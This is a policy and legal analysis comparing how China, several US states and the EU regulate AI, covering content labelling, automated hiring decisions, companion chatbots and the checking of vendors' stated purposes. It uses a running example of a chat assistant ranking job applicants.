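The main rules are the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a compulsory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. In answers to journalists included in its notice of the Measures, 国家网信办's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the CAC explains that the Measures fill in labelling duties from earlier rules. Two of those rules still determine much of the scope. The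 Deep Synthesis Provisions of 2022 cover online services that use AI to generate or edit text, images, sound or virtual scenes, which Chinese regulators call "deep synthesis". The Interim Measures of 2023 cover generative AI services for the public.

### The services in Article 17

Whether a service must put a visible label on its output depends on Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. In the English translation, AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the article lists five types of service:

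- services such as smart dialogue and smart writing, which simulate a person to generate or edit text
- services that generate speech, including imitated voices, or significantly change the features that identify a speaker
- services that generate images or video of people, swap or manipulate faces, or control gestures
- services that generate or edit realistic immersive scenes
- other services that can generate or significantly alter information

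The duty covers listed services "which might cause confusion or mislead the public". In English, this phrase could describe all five listed types or add a condition that a service has to meet. The official Chinese text, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (Cyberspace Administration of China [CAC], 2022), reads more naturally as a condition. In its answers to journalists, the CAC also treats possible confusion as what distinguishes these services from others.

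The fifth item covers nearly every generative service, so the possible-confusion condition is almost the only thing that can exempt a service from the visible-label duty. None of the rules defines confusion. The best guidance is a non-binding annex to the technical standard, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates in full. The annex's typical cases include text-to-image tools and music generators. A song rarely makes false claims, so the regulators presumably mean confusion about whether a person made it. The EU's deepfake rule is narrower because it applies only to content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

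Any other deep synthesis service has a lighter duty. It must offer users a labelling function and tell them that they may use it.

News reports tend to omit the condition. For example, China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) states that AI services must add both visible and hidden labels when they generate content. Labelling everything is also the safe course for a company, because the rules give little guidance on confusion.

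In the hiring example, the chat assistant is a smart dialogue service, so it would probably show an "AI-generated" notice around its ranking of the 200 applicants. The labelling rules add no requirements for requests about jobs, so the notice would be the same if the officer had asked for a poem.

### Visible labels and metadata labels

The standard specifies what a visible label looks like. A written label must contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", plus a word for "generated" or "synthesised", although a small "AI" mark is enough on text. On an image, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side. On a video, the label must appear in the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code.

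A chat service can show a permanent notice on the screen instead of marking each answer. But if it lets users download, copy or export the output, the file must contain a visible label.

The second kind of label sits in the metadata, the descriptive information in a file's header, where people don't normally see it. Every deep synthesis service must add one, whether or not its output could confuse anybody. The standard requires a field called "AIGC", which holds a code for the file's status, the name or code of the service, and a unique number for the content. An optional field can hold a digital signature to protect the label from tampering.

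The Measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. The CAC explains that watermarks in media files and hidden marks inside text are still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Text that a user copies from a chat window into a post may therefore carry no hidden trace of its origin. The marking duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers text.

### Who has to do what

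The Measures divide labeling duties among four groups. The table lists the main duties, and AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) provides the duties in English.

| Who | Duty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating service | Put a visible label on output | An Article 17 service that might confuse the public |
| Generating service | Put a label in the metadata | Generating or editing content |
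| Platform | Show a notice beside a post | A metadata label, the user's declaration, or signs of AI |
| App store | Check an app's labelling materials | The app offers generative AI |
| User | Declare AI content and label it with the platform's tool | Posting the content on a platform |

A platform words its notice according to its evidence. If the metadata identify the file as AI-generated, the platform must state this as a fact. If the metadata contain no label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform states that it may be. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected to be AI-generated. The platform then adds its finding, its name and a new content number to the metadata for the next platform to read.

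A user who pastes AI text into a post and declares it as AI-generated therefore gets a notice saying only that it "may be" AI-generated.

The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves penalties to existing laws and to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities.

### Asking for a copy without a visible label

A film studio might not want "AI-generated" across footage it is still editing. Article 9 lets a user ask the service for content without a visible label, though the service may refuse. If it agrees, its user agreement must first make clear that the user must label the content and is responsible for how they use it. The service must also keep logs for at least six months. Under the official Chinese text, these must include information about who received the content, a detail AGORA's translation omits.

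Users do not have to give a reason for requesting content without a visible label. The service can't tell whether a customer who wants an unlabeled video of a politician is making a film or planning a fraud, and Article 9 doesn't require it to find out. The labeling duty passes to the user, who knows the purpose. According to the CAC, users must declare that the content is AI-generated and add a visible label before they release it to the public. A film studio that shows the footage only to its own editors never has to add one.

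In China, the service is responsible for the visible label unless the user asks to take over that duty, whereas in the EU the deployer is responsible from the start for visibly disclosing a deepfake or a published text.

Two other requirements reduce the risk of this transfer. Article 9 waives only the visible label, so the file must still carry its metadata label. A platform that detects that label must add a notice even if the user doesn't declare that the content is AI-generated. The logs can also be traced to a real person, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions require services to verify users' identities, for example through a phone or identity card number.

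The protection weakens if someone removes the metadata, which contains the number that links a file to a service's records. An investigator would then have to work out which service made the video, and might find that the service had deleted the logs after six months.

Article 10 of the Measures prohibits "maliciously" deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and supplying others with tools for doing so. Article 18 of the older Provisions bans using technical means to remove labels and doesn't mention malice. Because the Measures only add detail to the older rules, Article 18 presumably still applies, so someone who removes a label for a harmless reason may still break the rules.

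### Services for the public, and everything else

The 2023 Interim Measures apply to services that provide generated content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*) excludes companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes, cultural bodies and professional bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The rules therefore do not cover a bank's in-house assistant for summarising memos or a university laboratory that generates faces for a psychology experiment. They also would not cover an employer that built its own model to rank applicants, even though it makes decisions about members of the public.

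The exemption depends on who can use the service, so it can end without any change to the software. If the bank gives its assistant to customers, it is serving the public. Offering access through a programming interface, which lets other software call the model, can also count as serving the public, because the technical standard's definition includes it. It is less clear whether a company that supplies a model to a single business client is serving the public.

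The Deep Synthesis Provisions have no matching exemption. But they apply only to "internet information services", and a tool that a company runs for its own staff is hard to describe as one.

Content from an exempt tool can still need a label later. Article 10 requires users to declare AI-generated content they post on a platform, and the definition of such content doesn't depend on which service made it. If the bank posts a market report that its in-house assistant wrote, it apparently has to declare the report like any other user.

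### Where purpose comes in

The duty to add a visible label depends on both the AI service's function and the likely effect on the public. The duties of platforms and users depend on distribution, so a user who posts AI content has to declare it whether they want to inform, amuse or sell.

Purpose matters mainly in the exceptions. Where the state has separate rules for using generative AI in news publishing, film production or artistic creation, those rules take precedence, so what someone is producing can change which rules apply. The ban on maliciously removing labels depends on motive. Under Article 9, the user's plans matter but nobody has to record them, since a user who never publishes doesn't have to add a label.

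### Enforcement and the new upload rule

The CAC started a national campaign against AI misuse in April 2026. In the first phase, authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and agents) and 26,000 accounts, and removed over six million pieces of content, according to Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the results of the next phase up to 2 September as 5.61 million pieces of content, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

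These figures are little help in understanding how labelling is enforced, because the second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and the totals don't separate out missing labels. A more relevant headline from the same Hong Kong agency reports that 13,421 accounts were dealt with over false information that had no AI label. Because those cases involved falsehood as well as a missing label, they aren't evidence that the authorities pursue accurate but unlabelled posts.

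A Beijing court case raises the same doubt. A user posted AI-generated videos claiming that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work, and the host's agency sued for damage to its reputation. In March 2026, the court ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation, China Daily reports. The judges noted that the user had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources, but the claims were also false and defamatory, so the court might have reached the same result if the videos had been labelled.

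The biggest change to labelling in 2026 concerns short videos. Under the Measures, a platform only had to remind users to declare AI content. According to *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary on the state-run site China.com.cn, the main short-video platforms began requiring users to make this declaration when uploading from 14 June. The label on an AI video must appear within the first three seconds and measure at least 5% of the frame's width. Platforms refuse to distribute videos that break the labelling rules, and users who hide the use of AI risk losing reach or their accounts.

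Uploaders choose from six labels, including "Contains AI-generated content." The commentary suggests that other labels separate marketing from ordinary posts and fiction from real events. An uploader may therefore have to disclose that a video is an advertisement, but the AI label depends only on how the video was made.

### Companion services and agents

Separate rules for human-like companion services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to public services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. Providers must label AI-generated content and tell users they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must repeat the reminder in a conspicuous form, such as a pop-up. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds that services must remind users after more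 than two hours of continuous use.

This trigger is based on function, and it is unclear how far it covers general assistants. Xinhua describes the rules as excluding task-oriented tools for customer service, work, education and research. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), another report from the Hong Kong agency, describes the exclusion as covering such tools only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. Under this narrower version, a work assistant could come within the rules if it also regularly kept lonely users company. The phrase "capable of" in California's SB 243 raises a similar problem, but the Chinese definition depends on the interaction a service provides.

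The companion rules also prohibit providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A regulator may find such a goal hard to prove, but the rules separately prohibit content that flatters users excessively or induces emotional dependence, which officials can look for in the chats.

Related rules on digital virtual humans were still in draft in April 2026, when *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) described the CAC's public consultation on them.

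China so far has guidance and a draft standard for AI agents. The CAC and two other government bodies issued implementation opinions on 8 May 2026. A University of Hong Kong note, *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026), describes them as top-down guidelines that prioritise 19 scenarios in fields including healthcare, the courts, education and banking. The list resembles the EU's list of high-risk areas, but it guides development as well as regulation. In July, China's cybersecurity standards committee consulted on a draft security standard for agents, which recommends safeguards such as identity authentication and access control, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).

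### The same article in China and the EU

Suppose a man asks a chat assistant for an article about the planned closure of a local bus route, then posts it on social media. In China he must declare that AI wrote it. In the EU he doesn't have to label it if he is posting as a private person, because he is not a deployer. The table changes one fact of this example at a time.

| What happens | Must the person disclose AI use in China? | Must the person disclose AI use in the EU? |
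|---|---|---|
| A private person posts the article | Yes | No |
| A blogger with steady advertising income posts it unchecked | Yes | Yes |
| The blogger first checks the facts and takes editorial responsibility | Yes | No |
| The blogger posts an AI-written soup recipe instead | Yes | Probably not |
| The blogger emails the article to one friend | Apparently not | No |

In China, the platform also has to look for signs of AI and add a notice if the man doesn't disclose that he used it. A European platform that only hosts the post has no labelling duty under Article 50.

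The Chinese rule is easier for the person posting to follow, because they need to know only that AI wrote the text. The label is less useful to a reader, because it looks the same on a carefully checked article, an invented health claim and a recipe.

It is less clear whether light AI editing triggers a label in China, because the Measures cover text that AI "generated or synthesized" and, unlike the EU's marking duty, make no exception for minor changes. Suppose the man wrote the article himself and used AI only to correct his commas. If he were cautious, he would declare this article too, and readers would see the same notice as on an article written entirely by AI.

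## What do US state laws look at?

In the United States, most rules on how businesses may use AI come from the states, which have chosen different triggers. Colorado, California and Illinois regulate the use of AI in decisions about jobs, among other things. Several states regulate particular kinds of chatbot. Texas mainly bans developing or using AI with certain harmful intentions. California, New York and Illinois also regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. An employer that ranks applicants with a chat assistant may therefore have to give them an explanation in one state but not in another.

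### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was one of the first broad state laws on AI. It covered any AI system that, once deployed, "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", meaning a decision that seriously affects someone's access to things like a job, a loan, housing or health care. Coverage therefore depended on how a system was actually used, regardless of what the vendor intended.

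The "substantial factor" test was easier to meet than its name suggests. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was "capable of altering the outcome", whether or not it did. An AI-generated two-line summary of a CV could have met all three conditions, even if the recruiter also read the CV.

The act excluded chatbots that inform consumers, answer their questions and make recommendations, if a usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. But every exclusion on the same list, including those for calculators and spell-checkers, stopped applying if the tool became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The act would not have covered a chatbot without such a use anyway, so the exclusion added almost nothing, and a vendor could not keep its assistant out of the act by writing a good policy.

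Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of a high-risk system. Their duty to give deployers documentation was not limited to those uses. On its face, that duty could have applied to a vendor that sold a writing assistant because one customer had started using it to rank applicants. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments, notify people before a decision and offer an appeal afterwards.

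The act's rules never applied. Lawmakers moved the start date from February 2026 to 30 June. On 9 April, xAI, the developer of the Grok model, sued to block the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily barred enforcement on 27 April. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, adds that the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer.

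### The 2026 replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May. It repeals the state's 2024 AI act and applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, the new law drops the duty of care against discrimination, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

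The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. A deployer must give notice that it uses the technology, which it can do through a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties and, until 2030, must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation, if possible.

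The trigger is still actual use. The act covers "automated decision-making technology" used "to materially influence a consequential decision". This means the output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The second requirement is stricter than the 2024 wording, under which the output only had to be capable of affecting the outcome.

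That is hard for an outsider to establish, since only the recruiter knows how much the ranking counted. The attorney general's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, therefore proposed presuming that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it (or it screened what the decision-maker saw), and the outcome was consistent with it. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that this would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

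The notice also offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. The first required the factor to be trifling, while the second required only that it fall short of being "a substantial factor", so an output could count as de minimis if independent information played a significantly larger role. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general chose the second definition in a revised draft of 6 October. The phrase "substantial factor", which lawmakers had removed from the act, has thus returned through the rules with a more demanding meaning.

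Crenshaw supports that choice but objects to the presumption, which the October draft kept. In his view, it confuses correlation with causation because it covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. He is right, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer examined substantial other information and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis. Only the employer could hold such evidence. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

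In the hiring example, the officer might carefully read the ten best-ranked CVs before inviting those candidates. That could rebut the presumption for those ten, who have no reason to complain, but it would not for the other 190, whose CVs she never opened.

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) wanted a different presumption, under which general-purpose tools would not trigger the act as long as a human kept full authority over the decision, even if the human referred to the output. This would take the hiring example out of the act, because the officer had full authority to ignore the ranking. By contrast, the consumer group EPIC and two allies urged stronger rules at the end of October, when the public hearing took place and the rules were still drafts. Companies also have little time to prepare. Crenshaw notes that the rules keep the 1 January start date, and that the only relief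 is the attorney general's statement that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

### Colorado's exclusions for chat assistants

The 2026 act excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. This exclusion suits general-purpose products because it depends on what the individual does with the tool. A general assistant is outside the act when the officer asks it to summarize each CV, but inside when she asks which candidates are strongest. A summary that describes someone as "a strong candidate" is harder to classify because it contains a judgement about the person.

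The second way is a new version of the chatbot exclusion, with two conditions. The technology must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and it must have an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its content in one. The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had in autumn 2025 would have failed the second condition, because both allowed hiring uses with safeguards such as human review. A vendor can meet that condition by banning all use in consequential decisions.

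The first condition is less clear because the act does not specify whose intention counts. If "a person" includes the employer, the exclusion ends when the officer decides to rank applicants with the assistant. If it means only the vendor and others who supply the product, the assistant would not be decision-making technology, so an employer that ignores the vendor's ban would have no duties to the applicants under the act.

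The act's wording supports both readings. Lawmakers deleted the 2024 condition that ended the exclusion once someone used a chatbot for a consequential decision, which suggests that they wanted the exclusion to still apply after such use. But they wrote "a person" rather than "developer", a term the act defines. The act also preserves a deployer's liability for using a tool in a way its developer did not intend, so lawmakers had considered unintended uses. The broader reading fits the words better, but it would give the exclusion almost as little effect as its predecessor had, and courts are reluctant to read a provision that way.

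### When a Colorado developer owes anything

A deployer's duties depend on how it uses the technology, while a developer's depend on how it marketed and supplied it. A developer must provide documentation only if its technology was "marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold, or licensed" to materially influence consequential decisions. Learning that customers use the technology to rank applicants does not create this duty unless that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses.

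Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor that advertises help with any office task and excludes nothing is deemed to intend hiring uses, even if it never mentions hiring. In Colorado, the same vendor probably has no obligations, though the attorney general could argue that "any office task" amounts to marketing for hiring.

The August draft of Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require developers that do have duties to describe which types of consequential decision their product is and is not intended for. A company that builds an application on other companies' language models and sells it for consequential decisions would also have to obtain those companies' documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on. This may be impossible, because a company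 that supplied a model for general use may have no duty to write any documentation.

The act divides responsibility for discrimination in a similar way. In a lawsuit under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the product in ways the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. A deployer that goes beyond those uses bears the liability itself. The act generally voids contract clauses that would make a developer pay for a deployer's discrimination, or the reverse.

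### California and Illinois

California's rules on automated decision-making apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's, but they cover much less. The technology must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* as using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

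Under that definition, an officer who glances at a ranking and sends ten invitations has not been involved enough, at least for the applicants whose CVs she did not open. If she works through the CVs, the assistant falls outside the rules. The vendor's documents do not affect either result.

The rules are part of the state's consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses under that law. The law covers a business if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing that information. Colorado's act has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

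A covered business must give notice before it uses the technology, and it must let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It does not have to offer either if it uses the technology solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job when making a hiring decision, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The vendor of a dedicated CV ranker may have tested for this, but an employer that improvises with a chat assistant will find it hard to show that the assistant works. People also have a right to learn the specific purpose the business used the technology for, so the business must be able to state that purpose, even though the vendor may never have considered it.

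Illinois has a shorter rule, House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act with effect from 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and similar matters if it "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. They must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes.

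The law sets no minimum for how much the AI must contribute to a decision. An employer must still give notice if its hiring officer reads every CV but also consults an AI ranking. However, the notice provision refers to "an employee", so it may not cover applicants. The law imposes no duties on developers. New York City has a separate law on hiring tools, which applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion.

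### Laws on kinds of chatbot

Other state laws apply based on the service a chatbot provides. They cover chatbots that offer companionship or therapy, and each law excludes some ordinary assistants.

| Law | What it covers | What it leaves out | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, House Bill 452 | Chatbots that converse like a therapist, if "a supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe" they can help with mental health | Tools that give only scripted output, such as guided meditations | May 2025 |
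| Illinois, House Bill 1806 | Anyone who would "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" without a licensed professional | Self-help and educational material that does not purport to be therapy | August 2025 |
| New York, companion law | Systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" | Customer service, internal business tools, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help | November 2025 |
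| California, SB 243 | Chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Bots "used only for" things like customer service, productivity or technical assistance | January 2026 |

The New York and California laws have similar aims, but their exclusions affect general assistants differently. In New York, a vendor can rely on how it designed and marketed its product, so the vendor of an assistant sold for office work has a good case that the law doesn't cover it, even if some customers confide in it every night. California's exclusion depends on how people use the assistant, because it contains the word "only". If an assistant drafts spreadsheets for most customers but provides companionship to a few, it is not used only for productivity, and its operator would have to argue that it doesn't meet the law's definition in the first place.

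The mental health laws raise the same problem. Utah's trigger includes what a reasonable person would believe, so a vendor cannot escape it simply by avoiding the word "therapy". The text of the Illinois law does not settle whether a general assistant that never advertises therapy "provides" it to a distressed user who asks for help.

Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires operators of conversational AI services to estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to AI, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence and have a protocol for suicide risk. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a service is accessible to the general public if consumers can reach it directly, whether or not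 they pay, but an assistant restricted to a company's own workforce is not. This audience test keeps out some of the services that New York and California remove through exclusions, much as in China's rules on generative AI services.

### Laws that depend on intent

The Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026, bans intentional discrimination and systems made in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. Some of its other bans apply only if a forbidden aim was the developer's or deployer's "sole intent". That wording excludes nearly all general-purpose systems, because a company that develops an assistant for hundreds of tasks is very unlikely to do so solely for an unlawful purpose.

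Election deepfake laws also rely on intent. An early Texas law, passed in 2019, made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with "intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". Minnesota used almost the same words in 2023. Nearly all political speech has this purpose, so the intent requirement excludes very little. Other parts of the definition narrow these laws, such as the requirement that viewers could mistake the video for a real one.

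In 2024 California prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive election content with malice, and a second law required large platforms to block or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice, challenged both. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first law for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and held that federal law, which shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, overrode the second.

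Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, but in January 2025 another federal judge refused to suspend it before trial, partly because Kohls's videos were labelled as parody and so did not seem to fall under the law. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Together, the cases suggest that an intent or malice requirement does not protect a speech law if its definition of the forbidden content is too broad.

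### Laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply regardless of what a model is used for. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days.

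The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the same $500 million revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

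All three laws concern catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, so they do little for a rejected job applicant.

### Federal pressure on the states

The federal government is trying to restrict state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the Trump administration published a framework for national legislation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Neither overrides a state law by itself, since that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

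In April, the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 act. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

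This argument has little force against Texas's law, which punishes only intentional discrimination. It has more force against Illinois's employment law, which tests whether AI "has the effect" of discriminating. Colorado's 2026 act no longer contains the duty that the Justice Department attacked, and its notice and explanation requirements do not oblige anyone to equalise outcomes.

The replacement has not ended the dispute. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's pending case could delay the new act. Judging by the title of Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, considers the narrowing insufficient. But on 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date for both Colorado's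 act and California's rules.

### Ranking the applicants in three states

The table shows who would owe AI-specific duties under Colorado's act, California's decision-making rules and Illinois's employment law if the employer ranked its 200 applicants in February 2027. The results hold if Colorado adopts its October draft, all the applicants live in the state concerned, and Illinois's notice duty extends to applicants. In every row but the last, the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply.

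| What happens | Colorado | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer invites the top ten without opening the other CVs; the vendor sold the assistant for writing | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| The same, but the vendor had advertised it for ranking applicants | Employer and vendor | Employer | Employer |
| The same, but the vendor bans all use in hiring | Employer, or no one if the chatbot exclusion applies | Employer | Employer |
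| The officer reads all 200 CVs and reaches her own view, with the ranking as a minor check | Probably no one | No one | Employer |
| The employer is a shop with 15 staff, and the officer invites the top ten | Employer | Probably no one | Employer |

The vendor has duties only if it advertised the assistant for the task. Otherwise, the employer has the duty or no one does. This resembles the EU outcome when a vendor properly excludes hiring as a use and Article 25 makes the employer the provider, but Colorado's duties are much lighter than an EU provider's.

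An employer may still be unable to meet its disclosure duties. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, the employer must give each rejected applicant the principal reasons "with specificity", and a reference to internal standards is not enough. If a score about the applicant was one of those reasons, the employer must also disclose the score and the personal data behind it. Fisher Phillips warns that an employer fails to comply if it cannot explain how the AI influenced the decision.

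The officer can copy the ranking into a letter, but she may not know why one applicant came 11th and another 60th. She could ask the assistant, but its explanation might be plausible without matching how it arrived at the ranking. The vendor might be able to help, but the act requires it to help only if it sold the assistant for such decisions.

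## How can a stated purpose be checked?

A vendor may offer a chat assistant for writing letters while its customers use it to rank job applicants. An authority applying a purpose-based rule may have to establish what the vendor offered the assistant for, what a customer did with it, or both. It can find evidence of the offer mostly in documents the vendor wrote for others to read, but evidence of actual use is mostly in records that the vendor and the customer keep private, if they keep any.

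Evidence of a system's stated purpose is only weak evidence of how it is used, since an assistant may be ranking thousands of job applicants a week even though its vendor forbids using it for hiring.

| Evidence | What it can show about the vendor's purpose | What it can show about actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals and advertising | Which uses the vendor described or promoted | Very little |
| Contracts and usage policies | Which uses the vendor allowed or excluded | What the customer promised |
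| System prompts | The task the vendor set up the product to do | The task the customer set up, if the customer wrote the prompt |
| Tool permissions | What the vendor built the product to reach | What the system could have done, such as send rejections |
| Usage logs | Whether the vendor knew about a use | The requests themselves |
| Complaints | Whether anyone had warned the vendor | Single cases, if the person knew that AI was involved |
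| Audits | Whether the product matches its documents | How the tool treated the people in the auditor's data |

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before a user types anything. An instruction to score every CV out of ten reveals a hiring purpose, even if the product's brochure never mentions one. If the employer wrote that instruction, it is evidence against the employer, which may have changed the system's purpose. But a general assistant's prompt has to suit every customer, so it is unlikely to mention hiring. Companies can also rewrite prompts quickly, so an authority would need dated copies.

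Tool permissions determine which files and programs the assistant can use. An employer that connects its assistant to a database of applicants probably has a reason to, but the connection doesn't show whether the assistant ranked the applicants or only corrected their phone numbers.

Usage logs are the best evidence of what happened. Complaints are often the worst, because the people affected may not know that an AI system was used. In the hiring example, the 190 applicants who heard nothing don't know that an assistant ranked them, so they can't complain about the ranking.

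### Checking a provider's own classification

Under the AI Act, providers classify their own systems. The Act's checks are strictest for a provider that admits its system has a use listed in Annex III but claims one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3).

Article 6(4) requires that provider to write down its assessment before the sale. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system is on the list, name the exemption and the reasons for it, and explain why the system does not profile people. The provider must give authorities the document on request. The vendor of a CV format converter would therefore have to state in writing, before the first sale, what the converter does and doesn't do with a CV. If the vendor later added a feature that rates applicants, an inspector could compare the product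 with that statement.

Article 49(2) also requires the provider to enter the exempted system in a public EU database. Under the European Commission's current *Annex VIII*, an entry includes the provider's details, the product's name and intended purpose, the exemption claimed and whether the product is still on sale. The July 2026 amendment removed two items from the entry, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the countries where the provider sells the system. Both appear in an earlier version of the annex, Statewatch's *Annex II*.

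In the amendment's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers still called registration crucial for public accountability, but wanted it to be simpler and more proportionate. They noted that national authorities can request the full assessment, which protects the authorities' position better than the public's. A rejected applicant can now find out that a vendor claims its converter does only a preparatory task, but not why the vendor thinks so. The removed summary of grounds was the part an outsider could have disputed. Officials also can't tell from a database entry whether the product is on sale in their own country.

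The public can see less about systems used for policing, migration and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, providers register these systems in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. An exempted system's entry there doesn't include which exemption the provider claimed.

Article 49 also provides some evidence of actual use, because public authorities must register before they start using a high-risk system from the Annex III list, except for critical infrastructure. The database will therefore include a town hall that uses a CV ranker, but not a private employer that uses the same product.

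If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider has wrongly classified a high-risk system as exempt, it evaluates the system under Article 80 and can reclassify it. The European Commission's *Article 80*, a summary of the procedure, explains that the provider must then make the system comply or face fines, and that the authority can take provisional measures if the provider does nothing. If people use the system in other countries, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states.

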